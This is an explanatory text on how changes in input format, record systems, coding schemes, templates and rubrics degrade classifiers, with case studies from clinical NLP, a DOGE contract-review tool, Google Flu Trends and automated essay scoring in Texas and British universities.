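Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because a new format may correct some answers while spoiling others. Romanou and colleagues separate the two effects by dividing up the variance of the results. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

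Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

where the second term covers different versions of the same question. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time on every version, which makes the total variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it always gets the same 80 questions in 100 right, all of the variance is between questions. If it gets every question right in 8 versions out of 10, all of the variance is within questions. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second the result for any one document depends on its version. The share within questions was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because each version ran only once, these shares may include some ordinary randomness in the output.

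Similarly, the human annotators in Hua and colleagues' study found that for 27 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right, even though average accuracy was stable.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes software from IBM Research that makes one small change to a text at a time, chosen from a catalogue of 68. Many of the changes happen in ordinary use, such as hard line breaks in text pasted from an email, tabs in place of spaces, or bullets in place of numbers. The paper gives examples of individual answers that changed as a result. When a science question asked which of several objects was opaque, a model correctly chose a brick wall. After the software doubled some of the spaces in the question, the model chose stained glass windows.

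Tran lists 12 such flips and describes them as a preview of a larger study. They show that a harmless edit can change an answer, but not how often this happens or which models are most affected. Tran selected the examples and does not name the models. The scoring picks the option with the highest probability, so a flip may mean only that two options were nearly tied. Over all 1,172 questions, extra whitespace lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, a net loss of about four answers.

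Another edit, swapping easily confused words such as "of" and "off", lowered average accuracy by 0.85 points, or about 10 answers. Around 50 answers changed on each model, so roughly 30 would have gone from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The catalogue also lists possible reasons why each change might affect a model, usually involving tokens, but Tran does not claim to have shown which property of the text causes the harm.

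### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a tool to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). It used OpenAI models to label contracts "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the flagged contracts and reported on them that June.

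The code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document. ProPublica puts this at about 2,500 words, though at six characters a word, including the space, it would be nearer 1,700. The limit applied to both of the tool's passes, one to extract details such as the contract's value and one to decide whether the contract was "munchable". Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

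With a limit like this, the label depends on the order and length of a document's parts. Suppose two contracts describe the same work in the same words, but one has a longer set of standard clauses at the front. If the description starts at character 8,000 in the first contract and 12,000 in the second, the model receives at least part of it from the first and none from the second. According to ProPublica, the opening pages of the real contracts contained only sparse summary information.

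The clearest error that fits this explanation involved a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model returned "not found" for every field but still labelled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The fields could also have been missing because the text wasn't extracted. Either way, the tool treated missing information as a reason to cancel, when it could have sent the contract to a person. The limit may also explain why the tool flagged very few contracts for involving diversity programmes, although it was instructed to look for them. Procurement experts said such details seldom appear in the first few pages.

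Other errors had different causes. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica traced errors in the values to outdated versions of contracts and to irrelevant numbers on the page. The tool also flagged internet services for VA offices because its instructions protected only "direct patient care" and did not define the term well, which giving the model the whole document would not have fixed. ProPublica does not report a rerun with complete contracts, so the share of errors caused by the length limit is unknown.

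The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. It is unclear whether the tool's label led to any of these cancellations. Lavingia said people reviewed every contract before termination and VA staff corrected the wrong values. The department said its experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Outsiders have had difficulty checking this. ProPublica reports that Senators Blumenthal and King called the VA's list of cancelled contracts "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

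## Changes of template, coding scheme and record system

Organisations often change their forms, codes and software for reasons that have nothing to do with a classifier. A hospital may buy a new record system because the supplier has stopped supporting the old one, or shorten a form because staff find it tedious. These are administrative changes, and they can affect a model in several ways:

- A field gets a new name or number. Software that looks for the old one finds nothing and may treat the value as missing.
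- A template adds a default sentence to every document. Words that used to separate some documents from others now appear in all of them.
- A new list of codes replaces an old one. Some old codes have several new equivalents, and others have none.
- A rule changes what staff have to write. Details that they used to record disappear from the notes, although the patients are no different.

*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) recommends retesting a medical text system after changes to codes or documentation rules. It adds that a system built on a hosted language model can change when the supplier replaces the model, even if the documents and the hospital's own software stay the same.

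### A template that adds "denies chest pain"

Suppose a hospital uses a word-count model to flag notes about possible heart attacks. The constant is −2.5, and the weights are +1.8 for "chest", +1.2 for "pain", −1.9 for "denies" and zero for everything else. Each word counts only once, however often it appears. "Denies" has a negative weight because in medical notes it means the patient said no when asked about a symptom.

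The hospital then introduces a template that puts "Denies chest pain" in every note. Doctors are supposed to delete the sentence when it is untrue, but a busy doctor may forget.

| What the doctor typed | Score without the default sentence | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain since this morning | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Twisted ankle playing football | 0.08 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model no longer flags the patient with chest pain. All three words now appear in both notes, so their weights add 1.1 to both sums and can't separate the two patients. If the doctor remembers to delete the sentence, the first note still scores 0.62, so the misses depend on which doctors edit their notes.

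A model that counted repeated words would do better here, because the first note would contain "chest" and "pain" twice and score 0.83, while the ankle note would still score 0.20. But retraining on the new notes could make the results worse, because the simplest version of TF-IDF gives a value of zero to any word that appears in every training document. The retrained model would then ignore "chest" and "pain" even when a patient had chest pain.

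An encoder or large language model can distinguish a denied symptom from a reported one, but the default sentence can mislead it too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a heart problem. Under the old system, doctors asked 300 patients about chest pain and typed "denies chest pain" in their notes, and only 3 of those patients (1 per cent) had a heart problem. The new system puts the sentence in all 1,000 notes, so 5 per cent of the patients with it in their notes have a heart problem. The words are no longer evidence that anyone asked the question. This is concept shift, as with the intake form that printed "CHEST PAIN: YES". Removing the sentence before scoring would restore the word-count model's original scores, but it would also delete the same words where a doctor had deliberately typed them.

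Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) warn in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* that templates in real records can insert default examination findings that nobody observed.

### Intensive care before and after a new record system

Some of the clearest measurements of an administrative change come from structured data, where each value has its own coded field, rather than prose. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The public version disguises dates to protect patients' privacy, so earlier researchers had mixed the years together when they split the data for training and testing. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real year of each stay and used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays to predict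 which patients would die in intensive care and which would stay longer than three days.

In 2008, the hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision, which used different codes for the same measurements. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. A model trained on the old codes would treat a new patient's heart rate as missing, even if it had been measured.

For every year from 2003, the researchers trained each model on all earlier years and tested it on that year. They compared the raw codes with a version in which clinical experts had sorted 181 codes into 68 groups by meaning, so that both heart-rate codes counted as the same measurement. The table shows the results for predicting death. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for data that arrives in sequence.

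| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Each loss is the drop in performance from the first test year to the worst later year. The random forest had the largest loss, 0.29, which grouping the codes reduced to 0.06. Grouping helped the LSTM less, leaving a loss of 0.13. For length of stay, grouping reduced the random forest's loss from 0.10 to 0.03.

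The study measured the losses and their timing, and the researchers inferred that the new record system was the main cause. The grouped results support this much more strongly than the timing does, because they cover the same patients, years and outcomes, whereas treatments and patients also change over the years. Grouping also leaves fewer gaps in the data, which could improve a model even if the codes had not changed. But grouping raised the random forest's AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.86 when the researchers mixed the years together. The change of codes therefore probably caused most of the difference between a loss of 0.29 and one of 0.06. The study does not show what caused the remaining losses.

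Retraining every year did not solve the problem quickly. Only GRU-D began to recover on the raw codes, after about two years of new data. One likely reason is that most of the training records still used the old codes. Automatically grouping the codes using their written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but did not help the random forest or the LSTM recover.

These models and records are old, and the size of the losses does not transfer to text. A language model that reads the words "heart rate" does not depend on a code number. But a text system can fail in a similar way if it finds passages by a heading or field name that the hospital later renames.

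### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

In October 2015, the American health system moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which it uses to code diagnoses. The new list of codes was about five times as long as the old one. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) cites a finding that 27 per cent of the diagnosis codes had convoluted mappings between the two lists and 3 per cent had no mapping.

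Lee and colleagues used insurance claims from about 1.2 million patients with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure and stroke. They converted the old codes to new ones with an official mapping and kept only the first three characters of each code, which give the general category. This avoided the simple mismatch of names that affected the raw intensive-care codes.

They trained a neural network on patients up to the end of 2013 and measured its AUROC month by month. The AUROC declined gradually, then fell quickly between October and December 2015. The paper shows this fall in a graph but does not state its size in the text.

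The researchers attribute the fall to the new codes because of its timing. They also found that some categories, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, became about twice as common or more after the change. A chronic disease is very unlikely to spread that fast, so this is good evidence that the recording had changed, but weaker evidence that the change caused the loss of accuracy. The graph arranges patients by the date of the prediction, and the model used only records from before that date. Even in December 2015, no more than three months of a patient's history could have been in the new codes. If the codes caused the fall, the model must have depended heavily on recent visits.

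The change in how doctors coded the predicted diagnoses, heart failure and stroke, is a less likely explanation. Those diagnoses came 90 to 360 days after the prediction, so a loss caused by their new codes should have begun by July 2015 at the latest.

Lee and colleagues also reweighted the old records so that each code was about as common as in the new ones. Six models that predicted heart failure 360 days ahead were between 53 and 54.2 per cent accurate on records from 2016 onwards, in a dataset with equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. Reweighting raised their accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the prediction evidently remained difficult. Without a comparable accuracy figure from before the change, it is hard to say how much of the loss reweighting recovered.

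A new record system can also alter the outcomes that researchers use to judge a model. *Impact of Dedicated Nurse Time* describes a clinic that moved from the Cerner record system to Epic in October 2018. The recorded share of patients who met all of its diabetes-care measures fell from 40.0 to 24.6 per cent. The researchers attribute this to changes in documentation and reporting, not to worse care. The share returned to 40.6 per cent after a nurse began reviewing the patients, but staff may also have been getting used to the new system by then. The study did not involve a classifier, but one that predicted which patients were missing care could have seemed to lose accuracy only because the clinic's records had changed.

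### How much of a clinical note is typed

A new template can change a large part of a clinical note, because staff type less than half of the text. Rule and colleagues used data from the record system at Oregon Health & Science University to trace where the text in outpatient notes came from. In 2018, staff typed 29.4 per cent of the average note and copied 14.7 per cent, and templates supplied the other 55.9 per cent. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, so a typical 2018 note may have contained only about 190 typed words.

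The shares of typed, copied and imported text vary between hospitals and departments. *Identification of Semantically Similar Sentences in Clinical Notes* (Mahajan, Poddar and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study of 23,630 notes in which staff had typed 18 per cent of a typical note, copied 46 per cent and imported 36 per cent. Rule and colleagues cite another in which eye doctors had typed only 9 per cent. Software that drafts notes from recorded conversations may have changed all these figures since those studies.

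Copying can also make the effect of a new template more gradual. In 2018, the median note repeated 58.8 per cent of its words from the same author's previous note about the patient. Text from an old template may therefore keep appearing in new notes long after the hospital has replaced it, so comparing notes from before and after the change would not fully separate the two templates.

Documentation rules also affect the typed part. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid reduced its documentation requirements for outpatient visits in 2019 and changed them again in 2021. If doctors responded by leaving out details they had recorded mainly for billing, a model might lose some of the words it relied on. Rule and colleagues' data end in 2018, so they do not show whether this happened.

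### Forms that do not read like prose

A new record system can also change the grammar of a note. Fu, Vassilaki and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions*, studied how three institutions recorded whether older patients could dress, wash and feed themselves. One of them, an academic medical centre, moved from the GE Centricity record system to Epic in 2018.

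Under the old system, one template said that the patient reported "being able to complete the following tasks on their own" and then listed them. Another began "PATIENT NEEDS ASSISTANCE WITH THE FOLLOWING" and gave a similar list. A search for words such as "housekeeping" would match the notes of both patients who needed help and patients who didn't. Software that also used the context of each word could handle the first type of template, because a full sentence stated whether the patient could do the tasks.

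The new system used a questionnaire instead, with entries such as "Do you have difficulty dressing or bathing? No". The same software failed on these because it processed one sentence at a time, and the answer was not in the same sentence as the question. The researchers identified these failures by reviewing the software's errors by hand, which gives more direct evidence of the cause than a fall in accuracy after a particular date.

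Mayo Clinic also moved from a GE-based system to Epic in 2018. *Application of a natural language processing algorithm to early asthma ascertainment* describes how researchers there checked an existing algorithm for finding asthma in medical notes by comparing its results in the new system with human reviews of 303 randomly selected children's records.

### Housing status at three health systems

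Homelessness is a useful test because it often appears in notes as a form entry. Hatef, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model*, list "patient is not homeless", "homeless: 1" and "homeless: yes" as ways of recording it. The table adds two entries based on errors they found and shows how two simple methods would handle all five. One looks for the word "homeless", and the other does the same but ignores the word if "no" or "not" comes before it.

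| Entry in the note | Likely meaning | Word search | Search that checks for an earlier "no" or "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient is not homeless | Not homeless | Flags it wrongly | Correct |
| homeless: yes | Homeless | Correct | Correct |
| homeless: no | Not homeless | Flags it wrongly | Flags it wrongly |
| homeless: (blank) | Not recorded | Flags it wrongly | Flags it wrongly |
| homeless: 1 | Depends on the form | Flags it | Flags it |

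The number 1 could mean "yes", the first option on a list, or a count of episodes. A language model also could not reliably identify the meaning without the form's key. Hatef and colleagues did not test these expressions separately, but found that negated and empty entries were a common source of false alarms.

They developed rule-based systems at three American health systems, all of which used Epic. Each site adapted the method to its own notes, and the results varied widely. Precision in the table is the share of flagged patients who had a housing problem according to the site's own reference standard.

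| Health system | Reference standard | Patients with a housing problem | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | Questionnaire | 50% | 85% | 69% | 73% |
| Kaiser Permanente Mid-Atlantic | Questionnaire | 10% | 68% | 89% | 45% |
| Kaiser Permanente Southern California | Review of records | About 50% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing the precision figures is misleading because housing problems were much more common in some of the datasets than in others. If half of the Mid-Atlantic patients and only 10 per cent of the Johns Hopkins patients had had a housing problem, each site's sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of about 86 per cent at Mid-Atlantic and 23 per cent at Johns Hopkins, reversing their ranking.

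Southern California's near-perfect result comes from a final test on only 60 patients. About 30 of them had no housing problem, so a system with an actual false positive rate of nearly 10 per cent would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing no false alarms. The site also checked the system's answers against full medical records, while the other two used questionnaires. If a patient reported a housing problem on a questionnaire but no doctor had mentioned it in the notes, the system would be marked wrong for missing it.

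The study therefore measured how well three locally adapted systems agreed with three different standards, not how much accuracy one system lost when it moved. The closest evidence of such a loss is that the original Johns Hopkins rules produced a long list of false-positive phrases in Southern California before the team there revised the rules. Hatef and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is generally valid for similar health systems, but say a true test would require running the modified versions at every site. The results are better evidence that the method can be adapted than that a finished system can be moved unchanged.

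*Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* describes a similar project, in which an American research network shared six algorithms for identifying patients with particular conditions. The text components varied in performance, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between clinical documents.

### Systems tested on newer notes

Changes to templates can also affect privacy. Before researchers use medical notes, de-identification software removes names and other details that could identify a patient. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) compared one commercial system's output with human labels and found drops in performance. Some identifiers no longer appeared in the same form as in the system's training data, and the researchers traced this to new templates and workflows. Their explanation is more credible because they observed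 the change in the text directly, although this does not show how much of the drop it caused.

A recent system for cancer patients also scored lower on new notes, but the cause is less clear. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to find six side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, a group of cancer drugs. The system also extracted how severe each side effect was, whether the doctor attributed it to the drug, and how certain the doctor was. Its F1 for detecting current side effects was 0.92 on 263 older notes. The researchers then ran it on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, without letting its output affect patients' care, and its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

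These scores measure slightly different things. The 0.92 is for detecting whether a side effect was present, while the later scores combine severity, blame and certainty. The score for the older notes also averages the F1 for notes with a side effect and the F1 for notes without one, and it is unclear whether the later scores do the same. Some of the drop is probably real, because scores for individual questions fell too. F1 for whether the doctor blamed the drug was 0.92 for current events and 0.94 for past ones in the older notes, but 0.77 in the new ones.

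Gallifant and colleagues say the decline probably came from a combination of different patients, new templates and changes in how clinicians write. This is plausible, but they report no test of it in the main text. They could have compared accuracy on old and new templates, or copied some older notes into the new templates and rerun the system.

A change in how common the side effects were (label shift) could also cause a fall this large. A system that finds 95 per cent of side effects and has a false positive rate of 5 per cent has an F1 of 0.95 if half of the notes describe a side effect, but 0.79 if only a tenth do. The new notes also included radiology reports, emergency records and discharge summaries, and a single research assistant labelled most of them. Any of these could have lowered the score without a change of template. The trial is good evidence that the results on older notes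 overstated how well the system would work in routine use, but it is not good evidence that new templates were the reason.

### Google Flu Trends

Sometimes the organisation that runs a model also changes the model's input. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used the frequency of certain Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. It was not a document classifier, but it relied on a similar link between what people typed and whether they were ill.

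*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013, the system predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported.

Google had meanwhile changed its search engine to try to make it more useful. In 2011 it began suggesting related search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Someone who searched for "cough" might then click on a suggestion about flu and add to the count of flu searches without having flu. These changes could have altered the relation between searches and illness that the flu model had learned.

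Lazer and colleagues measured the errors by comparing the estimates with the CDC's figures, and inferred that changes to the search engine were a likely cause. Another common explanation was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. The researchers thought this might have contributed but could not explain why the estimates stayed too high for about two years. They could not test the effect of the redesign directly, because Google had not published the model's full list of search terms and outsiders could not rerun the model on searches from an unchanged version of the site.

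## Automated marking of student writing

Changes in style are hard to handle in essay marking because style is often part of what is being marked. On the Texas state reading tests, an essay earns up to three points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to two for language conventions. A scoring program trained only on the total cannot separate the two.

### How a scoring engine learns to mark

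A scoring engine is a classifier trained on answers that people have marked. It uses measurable features of the text, which *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes as proxies for the qualities examiners care about. An engine can't measure the strength of an argument directly, but it can count words, paragraphs and rare vocabulary, and these counts often correlate with high marks.

Essay length can be a very good proxy for marks. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between word counts and human marks in one public collection of student essays, so word count alone could account for half of the variation in marks (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Able students may have more to say, or examiners may be too impressed by long essays. A program trained on the marks would use length in either case. The study also tested a language model that marked from a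 rubric. It relied on length less than the human markers did on that collection, but somewhat more than they did on another.

A marking engine can misgrade essays when a proxy it relies on, such as length, stops tracking the quality of the writing. Suppose an engine gives 0.5 points plus 0.01 for each word, up to a maximum of 5. An argument made in 400 words scores 4.5, and the same argument made in 250 words scores 3. If teachers start telling students to be concise, marks will fall even though the arguments are as good as before.

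### Nonsense essays

Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, helped publicize this weakness with the BABEL Generator, a program that writes grammatical but meaningless essays full of key words. In 2014, one of these essays scored 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, a writing tutor that used the same technology as the second reader of essays for a business-school admission test, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* reports high scores on every engine tried, including e-rater, which supplies one of two scores on essays in the Graduate Record Exam (GRE). A commentary from the National Education Policy Center lists length, the number of paragraphs and long, uncommon words among the features the software rewarded.

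Educational Testing Service, which developed e-rater, responded with research on detecting BABEL essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) studied whether an engine could flag these essays without also flagging valid student work. Perelman objected that this solved a problem that did not exist, since the generator was a research tool that no student could use in an exam. His original point was that students could put the same proxies into any essay.

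The nonsense essays are good evidence that an essay could get a high mark from those engines without a coherent argument. But they were written to trick engines that are now more than a decade old, and they don't show how often those engines gave genuine essays the wrong mark.

### The Texas scoring engine

In December 2023, Texas began using a scoring engine to mark written answers in its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). A redesign of the tests had increased the number of written answers six- or sevenfold, and the state expected the engine to save $15 million to $20 million a year. The Texas Tribune reported that the engine learned from 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds.

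The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains how the engine and human scorers share the work:

1. The agency tests the engine on marked answers that were not part of its training. The engine has to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other, and its marks must have a similar distribution to theirs.
2. During the exams, the engine marks every answer on the English-language tests. People mark all the answers on the Spanish ones.
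3. At least 25 per cent of the answers in each grade and subject then go to human scorers.
4. An answer also goes to a person if the engine has low confidence in its mark or attaches a "condition code". The codes cover answers that are blank, very short, repetitive, copied from the test material, in another language or apparently off-topic. They also cover answers whose vocabulary does not overlap with the training answers.
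5. If a person marks an answer, that mark replaces the engine's.

The engine does not learn from the answers it marks. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine stops matching human scorers during the exams, staff pause scoring, reprogram the engine and rescore all the affected answers.

The rule about unusual answers is a sensible precaution against covariate shift. An essay full of slang or Spanish words should reach a human scorer. The rule is less useful when an unfamiliar kind of essay is written in familiar words. The 250-word essay above uses ordinary words and isn't very short, so an engine could give it too low a mark with high confidence.

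The agreement test can also hide poor marking of a small group's answers, because it uses an average. Suppose human scorers agree with each other on 70 per cent of answers. An engine would match that average and pass if it agreed with them on only 32 per cent of answers from a group that wrote a twentieth of the total, and on 72 per cent of the rest.

### The zeros of December 2023

Many more students than before scored zero on written answers in December 2023. Lori Rapp, the superintendent of schools in Lewisville, near Dallas, told The Texas Tribune that her district had a "drastic increase" in zeros. She said the district could not tell whether the test question or the new scoring engine was the cause.

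The state blamed neither and pointed first to the new rubric, the rules for awarding marks. In December 2022, a student could score zero only by leaving the answer blank, but after the redesign an answer with no coherent structure or evidence could also score zero. The state also said that students retaking the test perform differently from first-time takers, and most students who take it in December are retaking it. The second explanation does not fit Lewisville, where some students take the test for the first time in December, but the rubric could explain the zeros there.

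A new rubric is a form of concept shift and can have a large effect on scores. According to the Defender Network, the share of Texas fourth-graders who scored zero on the writing question rose from 3 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023. The 2023 test took place in the spring, months before Texas introduced its scoring engine, so human scorers must have given the zeros.

This makes the state's explanation credible, but the engine may still have made mistakes in December. Human scorers may also have given some of the December zeros, since answers that looked off-topic were supposed to go to a person. The most direct check would have been for human scorers to re-mark a random sample of the engine's zeros without knowing the original mark.

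The dispute continued after later tests. In NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system*, the Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, says that 45 to 50 per cent of students, depending on grade level, had scored zero. School leaders argued that their students were improving on other tests. The state again attributed the zeros to the rubric, which gives an off-topic answer zero even if its grammar is perfect.

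A group of districts sued, and in July 2025 a court ruled against them. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the court's opinion quoted Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and was an expert witness for the state. Ho attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement.

### Requests for rescoring

Districts and parents can ask for a person to re-mark an answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) gives the number of requests for the reading tests and the number of scores raised in 2026. The News-Journal's 2025 figure for scores raised dates from late July, when the state was still reviewing requests.

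| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | No statewide figure | |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

The figure of 21 per cent is based on the assumption that all of the 2026 increases came from requests. Dallas says it requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024 and that 43 per cent of them gained points. That is more than the state's total for the year, so Dallas and the state must have counted different things, perhaps answers in one case and tests in the other.

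These shares are not error rates, because districts choose which tests to send. A district pays $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes, so it has a reason to send only the tests whose scores are most likely to rise. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that scores rose on three of the four tests Somerset sent. In Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, scores changed on 29 per cent of the 452 tests sent from grades 3 to 8 and 8 per cent of the 145 high-school English tests. North East reviewed its students' scores first and sent no tests.

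The fall from 28 to 21 per cent doesn't show that the marking improved, because the selection of tests sent for rescoring also changed between years. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that one district therefore sent tests that were two points away instead.

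The state also does not lower scores on review, which can make the first marker look too harsh. Suppose a second marker, no better than the first, would raise the marks of 20 per cent of essays and lower those of another 20 per cent. The first marks are then correct on average, but the state's records will show 20 per cent raised and none lowered.

Even a genuine disagreement between the engine and the human rescorers does not show who was right, as the court noted in its 2025 opinion. The state emphasises that reviews changed fewer than 0.5 per cent of all open-ended reading answers in 2026. This is not an error rate, because nobody asked for a review of most of the others.

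### Machine and human errors

The engine had given 58 per cent of the reading scores that the state raised on review in 2026, and people had given the other 42 per cent. But the engine marks about three-quarters of all answers, according to News-Journal. Relative to the number of answers each had marked, people's scores were raised about twice as often as the engine's.

The engine is not necessarily the better marker, because human markers receive the borderline and unusual answers, which are the most likely to get a different mark from a second reader. A fair comparison would need the number of requests for each kind of marker, and preferably a random sample of answers marked by both.

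The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to dismiss as ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted about 450 of these tests for re-marking, and the scores of 85 per cent rose, nearly 40 per cent of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests submitted. The districts' selection of tests could explain why so many scores rose, but changes of four points suggest that the original marks were wrong. The engine might have had trouble with the way eight- and nine-year-olds write, or human scorers might have misapplied the rubric. News-Journal does not report whether the engine or human scorers gave the original marks.

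The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students gained credit in another correction, in September 2026, after content experts reviewed "text entry" answers, in which students type a number, word or short phrase. The agency gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". Spelling had clearly affected a mark for content, but the correction did not involve the engine, so it is not evidence of how the engine marks essays.

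### Three language models and 761 university essays

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a project led by the University of Cambridge, tested how well GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash could mark psychology essays when given a prompt. Students at three British universities had submitted the 761 essays for their degrees between 2022 and 2025, and staff had marked them out of 100. The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the essays and kept the best one for each model.

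The table compares the human marks with a weighted average of the three models' marks. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two marks) / (mean squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

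| University | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Human markers also disagree with each other. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, a fuller account of the same project, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory psychology units. The models' rank correlation with the human marks was well inside that range at Cambridge, near the bottom at Nottingham and below it at Manchester Metropolitan.

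The models gave too many middling marks. Corsi and colleagues report the average error at each level, measured on essays not used to choose the prompts.

| Human mark | Average error of the combined machine mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (first class) | −11.9 |

When the human markers put two essays 10 marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. A second human marker would also narrow the gap, because an unusually high or low mark is partly luck. If two people's marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, essays that the first person puts 10 marks apart will be 6 marks apart on average in the second person's marking. At a correlation of 0.47, the average gap would be 4.7 marks, which is still wider than the models' gap.

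The researchers could not easily stop the models from bunching marks in the middle. An explicit instruction not to do so improved no model's accuracy. Stretching the marks afterwards restored their spread but enlarged the errors on individual essays. Averaging the models' marks helped little, because the models made similar mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of essays, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors had been independent.

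### Length, vocabulary and complex sentences

OpRaise found that the models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with complex sentences, a wider range of words and more words that connect ideas. These effects were small but statistically significant, while the same features were mostly negligibly related to human marks. Of the 33 features that Corsi and colleagues measured in each essay, 20 were reliably correlated with the models' combined mark and five with the human mark.

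Part of this contrast may be statistical, because averaging three models removes some of their random variation and so strengthens any correlation that remains, whereas each essay had only one human mark. The pattern also varied by university, with the machine mark having the stronger correlation for 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but only 14 at Nottingham.

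These correlations don't show that adding words to an essay would raise its mark. Longer essays may also contain more evidence, and a model could be responding to the evidence instead. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to change an essay's style while keeping its argument, as others have done in studies of safety judges.

### Other studies of essay marking

Smith, Shore, Francis and their co-authors had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays against seven criteria, using four kinds of prompt. Times Higher Education reports that the marks were again compressed, with weak essays tending to be marked too high and strong ones too low, and that in one case the model and the human marker were 40 marks apart. On average, ChatGPT was usually more generous than the human markers, whereas all three models in the Cambridge-led study were harsher. A university therefore can't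 assume that adding or subtracting a fixed number of marks will work for every model.

The researchers suggested that more objective descriptions of each mark band might help models recognise very good and very bad work. The Cambridge-led study did not test new descriptions, but it did give the models each university's full rubric. The rubrics helped none of the models and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks.

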